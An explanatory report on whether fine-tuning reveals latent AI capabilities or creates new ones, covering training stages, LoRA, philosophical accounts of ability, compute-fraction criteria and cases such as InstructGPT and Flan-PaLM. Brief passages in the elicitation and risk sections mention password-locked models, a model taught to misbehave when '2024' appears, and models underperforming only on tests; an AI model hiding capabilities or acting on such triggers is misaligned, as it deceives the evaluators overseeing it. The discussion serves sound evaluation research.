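# When fine-tuning reveals an AI capability and when it creates one

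## Base models, fine-tuning and human baselines

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that has already had a longer, more general round of training. Developers fine-tune models to make them follow requests, to specialise them in a field such as mathematics or medicine, or to raise their score on one task. The second round is usually much cheaper than the first, yet it can raise a score dramatically. The model may have learned the ability in its first training without displaying it, in which case fine-tuning only revealed it, or fine-tuning may have created the ability. The difference matters to anyone who uses scores to judge how quickly AI is overtaking people at some skill.

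### What pretraining produces

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of general text through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

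The algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a model that gave it 1/8 has a loss of three. The objective includes nothing else, so the model learns grammar, historical dates and long division only to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

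The term "base model" usually means a model that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. If a fine-tune starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned several times, that model is the base.

### Why a base model may not answer a question

A base model has learned to continue text as it continues on the internet, where a question is not always followed by an answer. An exam paper continues with the next question, and a forum thread may continue with a complaint that the question has been asked before. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gives an example involving GPT-3, a 2020 model. If someone asks it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how "text on a random webpage" would continue.

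Users of base models learned to write the opening of a document that would naturally contain what they wanted. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) recommends starting with "This is a 1000 word essay on..." instead of asking for the essay as one would ask a person.

The strength of this effect varies by model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with no surrounding text. Another model judged whether each output took the form of an answer, correct or not. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 pretraining data included questions joined to answers.

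The same experiments show that a base model's score can reveal little about what the model can do. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without templates, which are fixed text placed around a question to present it as part of a conversation. On a 500-problem test, the same weights scored 69.0% with no template, 50.6% with a template written for Qwen models, and 0.0% with one from a different developer.

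### The later stages of training

In continued training, developers train a base model on new text, such as a large collection of mathematical writing, using the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining. They tend to call this midtraining when it is a planned stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase that mixes specialised data with general text and is shorter than pretraining but longer than ordinary fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) distinguishes it from the older practice of continued pre-training, which adds text from one field without trying to preserve the original data mixture. This report counts both as continued training because both train the model on a lot of new text from a field.

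Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a request and a good answer. The loss is again −log p, normally counted only over the answer's tokens. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of requests, with the aim of making the model do what people ask. According to the GRAPE tutorial, essentially nothing about the model changes except that it becomes more likely to complete a question with an answer, but this claim is contestable.

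Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, giving the right attempts a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no reward to work with if the model never produces a right answer.

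The reward can come from a program that checks the answer or from human judgement. OpenAI used human judgement for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. As OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on sample answers written by human labellers. The labellers then compared pairs of outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which output they would prefer. That model's predictions served as the reward. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

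Most developers now chain these stages together. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons in writing before it answers, it went like this:

| Stage | Training material | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | about 44 days |
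| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run, with extra mathematics, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning on examples | answers with the reasoning written out | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | pairs of a better and a worse answer | several days, with interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | problems with a reward for good answers | about 5 days |

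The number of days is only a rough guide to effort, because the later stages often ran on fewer chips and included repeated trial runs and a lot of testing. The team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days after the first release.

The line between base model and fine-tuned model is less clear for Ettinger and colleagues' model than it was for GPT-3. They deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data, and their stated goal was a base model from which later training can "easily" elicit skills such as reasoning and tool use. Before fine-tuning begins, such a model has already trained on material much like the fine-tuning data.

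### Changing only a few weights

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the leading shortcut, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is a small number. In GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304, or roughly one for every 1,500 in the original. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

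Although LoRA makes only a small correction to the model, it can match full fine-tuning. In the experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it did so on small and medium-sized sets of examples, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, which makes it a poor fit for continued training on a huge body of text.

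In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, and brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Twenty-six bytes seem too few to contain school arithmetic, which suggests that the model could already do it. The result is a little less surprising given that a Qwen2.5 base model of about the same size scored 79.9% on GSM8K without fine-tuning when Ettinger and colleagues tested it under their own set-up. Thinking Machines ran its main mathematical experiments on a Llama model because the Qwen models' pretraining data had improved their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what later fine-tuning adds.

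### Elicitation and creation

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, for example by improving the prompt, sampling many answers and keeping the best, or fine-tuning. Creation, which some papers call teaching, means giving a model a capability it lacked. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show when simply asked.

Two models can both score zero on a set of medical questions for different reasons. One might have medical textbooks in its pretraining data but respond to every question by writing another question, while the other has no medical text in its data at all. A few dozen examples of questions with answers might be enough to fix the first model, but the second would still have to learn medicine. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a latent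 capability and an absent one can look the same to anyone who sees only what the model does, and that both models may improve after fine-tuning. They add that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that is latent, while one that the model lacks takes more information to install.

The training method alone does not show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or created one. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) reject the view that fine-tuning on examples is imitation that only draws out existing capabilities, while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. The examples in supervised fine-tuning may come from a stronger model or a long computer search, in which case they can include solutions that the base model would never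 have produced. Reinforcement learning often keeps the model close to its starting point, and may then only make a rare right answer common. Li and Liu treat a higher score as evidence that training changed what a model tends to do, but hold that a claim of creation needs a different kind of evidence.

### Human baselines and the human range

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same task that the model attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to disclose how many people took the test, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. Few benchmarks disclose nearly this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that pose questions about images. It found a human baseline in 49 of them, and only one of those 49 mentioned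 a time limit. People given an hour for each question are likely to score quite differently from people given a minute, so a model can beat one baseline while falling short of the other.

The human range is the span of scores between a low baseline set by novices and a high baseline set by experts. A model crosses the range when its score goes from below the low baseline to above the high one. Crossing speed is measured as the number of days or years AI takes to do this, so a smaller number means a faster crossing. The measure follows AI Impacts, a research project on AI progress, which counts the years between when machines pass a beginner's score and when they pass the best human score available. Some crossings have been slow. Programs that play the board game Go took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level, which they reached before 1987, to superhuman play in 2017, according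 to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

Suppose novices score 40 on a task and experts score 80. A base model scores 35, but after its developer spends two days fine-tuning it, it scores 85. This is plausible, since models have beaten human experts after small fine-tunes in real experiments. Judging by the scores alone, the model went from below novice level to above expert level in two days, whereas Go programs took three decades to cross a similar range. The fine-tuning may have moved the model through the human range, or it may have revealed that the model was already above it.

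If fine-tuning created the capability, then AI can go from below novice to above expert in two days. If fine-tuning elicited a capability the base model already had, the score of 35 understated what that model could do. In that case, AI overtook the experts earlier and at an unknown speed, perhaps gradually over several generations of models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task, and other models that score below novices today may also be more capable than experts.

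## What it means for a model to have a capability already

To call some fine-tunes elicitation and others creation is to assume two things: that a model can have a capability without showing it, and that some capabilities are absent until training puts them there. The case for drawing a boundary between the two goes like this:

1. A model can fail at a task because it misread the request, so failing when asked does not show that the capability is absent.
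2. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator must therefore intervene in some way, if only by rewording the request.
3. With unlimited training, almost any network can learn almost any task.
4. If every intervention counted, almost every network would therefore have almost every capability, and the word would be useless.
5. So some interventions reveal a capability and others create it.

### Do the premises hold?

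There is plenty of evidence that models fail at things they can do. The Qwen model that scored nothing with the wrong template is one example. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence that a capability is missing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of the answer as possible causes. Researchers can also produce these failures on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) describes "password-locked" models, which display a capability only when the prompt contains a password. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have brought latent capabilities out of real models, sometimes long after release. None of this shows that any particular failure is superficial.

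Some intervention is necessary, but a rule that allows any prompt and forbids any change to the weights seems to put the line in the wrong place, even though it is easy to apply. A prompt can contain a whole textbook, from which a model might work out how to do something it could not do before. The fine-tune by Morris and colleagues changed the weights by only 26 bytes, less than a short sentence of text. Training can also leave the weights alone and adjust a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that the model receives along with the request. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* counts this as a kind of fine-tuning.

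The premise about unlimited training is too strong. The network has to be large enough and the data suitable, and even then the training may fail. But the argument needs only a much weaker premise, that some training gives a network a capability it lacked. Every language model is an example, since its weights start out as random numbers and its output as gibberish. If all training were elicitation, the network would already have been able to write essays when its weights were random.

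So the argument holds, but it supports only the modest conclusion that revealing a capability differs from creating one. It does not establish where the boundary lies, that the boundary is sharp, or that any single quantity marks it.

### Performance, capability and learnability

The distinction is much older than computers. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, notes that we can call a man a "knower" because he belongs to a kind of being that can learn, because he has learned grammar and can use it at will, or because he is using it right now. Learning changes him. Using what he has learned does not, or at least not in the same way, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to describe a builder as altered whenever he builds. The same three notions apply to models:

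| Notion | What stays fixed | What may vary | The same notion for a speaker of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | the weights and the prompt | nothing but chance | what she manages to say today |
| Capability | the weights, or very nearly | the prompt, the sampling, a light adjustment | what she could say after brushing up |
| Learnability | the design of the network | all the weights, with any amount of training | what she could say after years of lessons |

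Aristotle's test does not carry over directly, because fine-tuning alters the weights whether it reveals a capability or creates one.

Philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to do it. A model given questions in the wrong template is in much the same situation, since it has the general ability to answer and lacks only the right template.

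A model that needs a light fine-tune is more like someone who spoke good French at twenty and has not used it for thirty years. On her first day in Paris, she can hardly order a coffee and does no better than a tourist who never studied French. After a week, she can hold conversations, while he can only say thank you. We would naturally say that she could speak French all along, whereas he only had the ability to learn it.

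Speed alone doesn't distinguish relearning a language from learning it for the first time, since a Spanish speaker might pick up Italian quickly without ever having known it. A better sign is that a rusty speaker recovers more than she practises. She spends the week ordering food in Italian and finds that she can also talk about the weather. This sign is not decisive either, because the Spanish speaker will guess plenty of Italian words that nobody taught him. He has part of the ability already, and it is not obvious whether he should count as having known the language or as learning it for the first time.

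In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argues that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. The same person can therefore be able to do something in one sense and unable in another. Lewis can speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allow it, whereas an ape's do not. But his speaking Finnish is not compatible with the further fact that he never learned it, so "don't take me along to Helsinki as your interpreter". For a neural network, the facts might include only its design, which corresponds roughly to learnability, its weights too, which corresponds to capability, or its weights and the exact prompt, which corresponds to performance.

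Compatibility alone is too weak a test of ability, however. *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”* (2026) points out that a person's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Trump being president, but it would be absurd to say that the person can speak Finnish relative to that fact. Language models raise the same problem. A program that picks every token at random has some tiny chance of printing a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability, because having an ability requires succeeding reasonably reliably.

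How reliably a model must solve a task to count as having the capability is a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability P that a model solves a task within a given computing budget. If P is below a tiny number ε, the task is effectively impossible for the model. If P is at least δ, the model can do the task by more than luck. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model can learn. Li and Liu's "accessible support" also depends on a choice, because it is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a stated budget of sampling and search.

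### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

On a traditional philosophical account of ability, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in each direction. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, even though she was able to make it. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets might well take one if he tried, but he is unable to try.

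The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt this account to machine learning. In their version, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across questions, its output is reliably correct whenever aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output. Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and everything else around the model's core function. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean only that aiming at the task best explains the output, and they do not assume that models have intentions.

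They also propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model instructed to reply 57 to everything also gives the right answer here, but it fails the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. An evaluator following their procedure would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt, and check how often the rest were right.

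If a base model responds to an exam question with another exam question, this procedure does not count the failure against it, because the response was not an attempt to answer. The procedure also excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers, which an ordinary benchmark score would include.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several difficulties with the test. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be a relevant change, so the evaluator could not run half of the test. It is also unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memorisation. Behaviour alone may not show what best explains an output, in which case someone would have to look inside the model. If a model attempts the task on only a handful of questions, there is little evidence either way.

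Safety training could produce a counterpart to the aversion to red sweets. Suppose it worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that the training removed the ability. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it.

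For distinguishing elicitation from creation, the biggest gap in Harding and Sharadin's account concerns fine-tuning. They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, so its success doesn't directly show what the original could do. They allow that if very little computation is enough to make a model succeed, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability, but they don't say how little is enough. Prompts raise a similar problem. The requirement that the model be trying to do the task excludes a prompt that contains the answer for the model to copy. It does not obviously exclude a prompt that contains a grammar and dictionary of an unfamiliar language, because a model that used them to translate would really be translating.

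### A definition that looks inside the model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define capabilities by what goes on inside a network. They split each input x into two parts: an identifier, which indicates what to do, and the data x_d to do it to. In "add 23 and 34", the identifier is "add" and the data are the two numbers. A capability C corresponds to a function f_C from data to correct answers. The network processes its input in a series of L layers, and it possesses C if, for every input x with C's identifier, there is some layer l ≤ L such that

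Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here M is the model and Read_l is a linear readout, which computes weighted sums of the numbers in layer l. The right answer has to be present somewhere in the network in a form that is simple to extract, even if it never reaches the output. The readout has to be simple because a powerful enough one could work out the answer itself.

The definition applies only over a stated range of inputs. Jain and colleagues compare this to an electronic circuit that adds 8-bit numbers. The circuit can add within that range, but larger numbers make it overflow and give a wrong answer. A model might likewise recognise the mood of a passage in one language but not in another.

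They call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a real model to meet it. It requires the right answer on every input in the range, which would also exclude most human abilities. Nor does it entirely avoid the problem of intervention, because someone has to find the weights for the readout, usually by fitting them to examples, which is a small amount of training. In effect, the definition permits one kind of light adjustment and rules out others.

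Jain and colleagues also define when an existing capability C is relevant to a new task. Suppose fine-tuning on far less data than the model saw in pretraining adds a step g, so that the model now computes g(f_C(x_d)). C is strongly relevant if this gives right answers across the whole task, and weakly relevant if it works only on the kinds of cases in the fine-tuning data. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because it often works but fails on "definitely not bad".

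### Three imaginary fine-tunes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the answer key to a mathematics test, and its score rises from 35% to 100%. If a number in any question is then changed, the model will still give the old answer. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it is recalling answers, and the fine-tune has neither revealed nor created an ability to do mathematics. The fine-tune has, however, created an ability to recite the key. If the test has 500 questions with four options each, the key takes up only 1,000 bits, so even a small fine-tune could teach it. Harding and Sharadin would add that the model does have the ability to answer those 500 questions in a setting where it will never meet any others.

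Suppose a network contains a complete and accurate circuit for addition, but a single weight of zero cuts the circuit off from the output. Fine-tuning changes the zero to a one, and the network adds perfectly. This is surely elicitation. It counts as elicitation under Jain and colleagues' definition because a readout from a layer before the cut would have found the sums. It also counts under Harding and Sharadin's, but less directly, since no prompt would have produced a right answer and the only evidence is how little training the repair took. Real cases may come close to this. Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing capability, and they could remove some wrappers in their experiments by deleting a few weights.

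The example becomes less clear as the number of switches grows. A developer who sets ten switches is still connecting things that were already there. But if there are a billion, the switches are the network's weights, and setting them correctly is training from scratch. No specific number of switches separates the two cases.

Finally, suppose a fine-tune raises a base model's score from 35 to 85, and the developer applies the same fine-tune to an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network also reaches 85, the fine-tune was enough to create the capability without pretraining. If it stays at zero, the base model must have contributed something, but not necessarily the whole capability. Similarly, the Spanish speaker's head start over a newborn doesn't show that he already knew Italian. The comparison is useful mainly for ruling out the claim that the fine-tune created the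 capability alone.

### Is any line arbitrary?

The distinction between revealing and creating a capability can be useful even if there is no natural point at which one turns into the other. Many useful distinctions are vague, including the one between day and night, and that doesn't make them only a matter of how people choose to talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats ability itself similarly, accepting that there will be borderline cases and concentrating on the paradigm ones. For fine-tuning, the clear cases include reconnecting the addition circuit, which is elicitation, and teaching an untrained network to add, which is creation.

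This is a good answer, but it is less helpful if most of the fine-tunes people care about fall between the clear cases. The possible signs of creation can also conflict, which does not happen with day and night. For example, a fine-tune might use very little computation and still supply facts that were not in the model's earlier training data.

Another reply is that the right line depends on what the evaluator wants to know, as Lewis's account of "can" would suggest. Consider a model that knows little chemistry but could learn to design poisons from a month of training on published papers. Someone trying to bound the risk needs to know whether an attacker could afford that training; whether it would reveal the skill or create it hardly matters. Redwood Research similarly defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on a measure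 of risk in a particular deployment, including what a human adversary could achieve by fine-tuning. Such bounds are hard to get. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that test results are lower bounds, so safety measures have to allow for a model being more capable than it has shown, by an unknown margin.

The distinction sometimes matters even in risk assessment. An evaluator may want to know whether a model already has a dangerous skill and might use it in deployment, but training the model directly on that skill may teach it the skill. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. One remedy is to fine-tune on tasks other than those in the test, though this might miss a model that underperforms only on the test tasks.

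Measuring progress requires a stricter standard for capability than assessing risk does. To say when AI passed human experts, one needs to know what a model had already learned, so the month of chemistry training would have to count as new learning. A risk assessor can therefore say that the model is capable of designing poisons, and a historian of AI can say that it is not, without contradicting each other. But each must use the same standard throughout. If the historian allows a 2026 model a week of fine-tuning and a 2022 model only a prompt, part of the apparent progress between them will come from the fine-tuning.

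## Compute as the criterion, tested on instruction tuning

The simplest proposal is to count a fine-tune as elicitation if it uses a small enough fraction of the base model's training compute. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

compute fraction = FLOP in the fine-tune ÷ FLOP in training the base model

A common approximation for the compute of a training run is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) also uses it. If fine-tuning updates all the weights of the same model, 6N cancels out, and fine-tuning compute as a fraction of pretraining compute is the ratio of the two token counts. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens after pretraining on a trillion gives a fraction of 0.1%.

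The case for the criterion starts with the fact that pretraining improves a model slowly. Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so if ten times the compute adds 20 points to a score, another 1% adds less than 0.1 of a point. A fine-tune that adds 20 points using 1% of the pretraining compute must therefore do something that a little more pretraining would not. One explanation is that the model had already done most of the learning. Another is that the model learns the task much faster from fine-tuning data, because web text contains only a little about any one task, while a fine-tuning set may contain nothing else.

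Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured this mismatch in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. They calculated it from published results for fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and other techniques. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and those that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

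A compute-equivalent gain can be large just because extra pretraining hardly helps, even if the improvement itself is small. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard language benchmarks. A much larger GPT-3 would still tend to continue a question as a web page might, so scaling it up is an extremely inefficient way to get answers.

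### InstructGPT, PaLM and GPT-4

The best-known early cases of instruction tuning and similar light training look like this:

| Fine-tune | Compute fraction | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | about 1.8% | labellers preferred its answers 85% of the time | none |
| PaLM to Flan-PaLM | about 0.2% | 69.3% to 75.2% on MMLU | average rater: 34.5% |
| PaLM to U-PaLM | about 0.1% | 69.3% to 70.7% on MMLU | average rater: 34.5% |
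| GPT-4 before and after human feedback | undisclosed | 73.7% to 74.0% on multiple-choice exams | percentiles of people who sat the exams |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports InstructGPT's training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Fine-tuning on examples took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Together, the two stages used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3 (64.9/3,640). Davidson and colleagues estimated only 0.31%, mostly because they put reinforcement learning at about 0.2%. They counted the tokens in the model's attempts, which probably leaves out much of the compute, since the actual run also included further updates on pretraining text.

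The results look a lot like elicitation. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting, and it answered a question on one short program only about half the time. Fine-tuning lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in pretraining text to limit the drop.

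Prompting GPT-3 with a few examples didn't close the whole gap, as labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The prompt may have been a weaker way to bring out the same ability, or fine-tuning may have taught the model something about what these labellers liked. People in this experiment judged answers but didn't write competing ones, so the results don't show where either model stood in the range of human ability.

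Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, continued training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text but with a different objective. The model had to fill in blanked-out stretches of text or continue a passage from its start. The resulting model, U-PaLM, gained 1.4 points over PaLM on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, gained 5.9 points, going by the score in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its fine-tuning is usually put at 0.2% of PaLM's original training compute.

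PaLM already scored twice as high as the average rater before either fine-tune, so neither took it past the human baseline. Even GPT-3 had beaten that baseline, with 43.9%. The baseline is low for a test of professional knowledge, only 9.5 points above guessing, and Tay and colleagues list no score for experts.

U-PaLM improved more on some other tests. Its sarcasm detection score rose from 69.1% to 86.1%, and it did better than PaLM on 19 of 21 difficult tasks. Tay and colleagues expected smaller gains on tasks that depend on knowledge, because the model had seen no new text. The two tasks on which it got worse were both of this kind. This fits the idea that light training helps a model access knowledge it already has without adding more.

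U-PaLM also shows that the fraction depends on the measure. It is 0.1% by FLOP, 0.16% by tokens, and about 0.8% by chip time. The last figure compares the run's 61,000 chip-hours (512 chips for about five days) with the 7.4 million that Davidson and colleagues give for PaLM's pretraining.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, so the model's results can't test any particular cutoff, but they do test the idea behind the criterion, that capability comes from pretraining. OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, with worked examples in the prompt. The average score barely changed. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, rising from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry and falling from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics, but the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers.

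The fine-tuned GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The base model probably already scored well within the human range on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not compare the two models on essays, because its method of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions. An evaluator who simply asked both models for an essay might have seen a large improvement after fine-tuning and taken it for a gain in legal skill.

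### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) generalized this picture into the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that makes it a helpful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in a consistent style, and used them to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

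Such a fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. If each of the 1,000 examples has 1,000 tokens and the model goes through the set ten times, it trains on 10 million tokens, or 0.001% of a trillion-token pretraining run.

Success with 1,000 examples would support the hypothesis but not prove it, because a model might learn something new from them. The choice of examples also matters. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The copies trained on task examples did far better on those tasks than the LIMA copy.

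This is a problem for the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. It is less of a problem for the compute criterion, because training on the mathematical examples also took very little compute. But the amount of compute doesn't show whether the model already had the mathematical ability and needed the examples to bring it out, or learned some mathematics from them. Later versions of the hypothesis replace "style" with a measure of how much information it takes to adapt the model.

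### Practice at the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues may provide the best evidence that fine-tuning with little compute reveals what pretraining has produced. They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began putting instructions and question-answering material into pretraining. The researchers call this "training on the test task", which means giving the model practice at the kind of task in the test, not leaking the test questions.

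They fitted the scores to this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

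The team then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical examples, or 200 million tokens, for GSM8K. After three passes through the data, the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Some older models that had been guessing improved by more than ten points. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, even the mathematical fine-tune has a compute fraction of only 0.06%.

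Much of the apparent progress between the two generations of models therefore came from training on the task. Once all the models had the same training on it, pretraining compute predicted their scores even better than before, as we would expect if pretraining creates the ability and fine-tuning reveals it.

For multiple-choice questions, the case for elicitation is strong. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the evaluator checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Newer models did better when the prompt listed all the options and the model had to choose one. The older models seem to have lacked familiarity with this format more than knowledge of the answers.

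The mathematics result is harder to interpret. A model might learn some mathematics from six hundred thousand worked examples, and models with more pretraining might learn more. The scores would then correlate with pretraining compute even though part of the ability came from fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

The early fractions were small partly because developers put most of their resources into pretraining. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, after which developers shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports that reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could multiply it by 10 or 100 before doubling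 a model's total compute, which implies a fraction between 1% and 10%.

This fraction has since become much larger for some models. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute to post-train its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model, which puts the fraction over 100%. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. If nearly all the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, the fraction for Composer 1 was at least about 5%.

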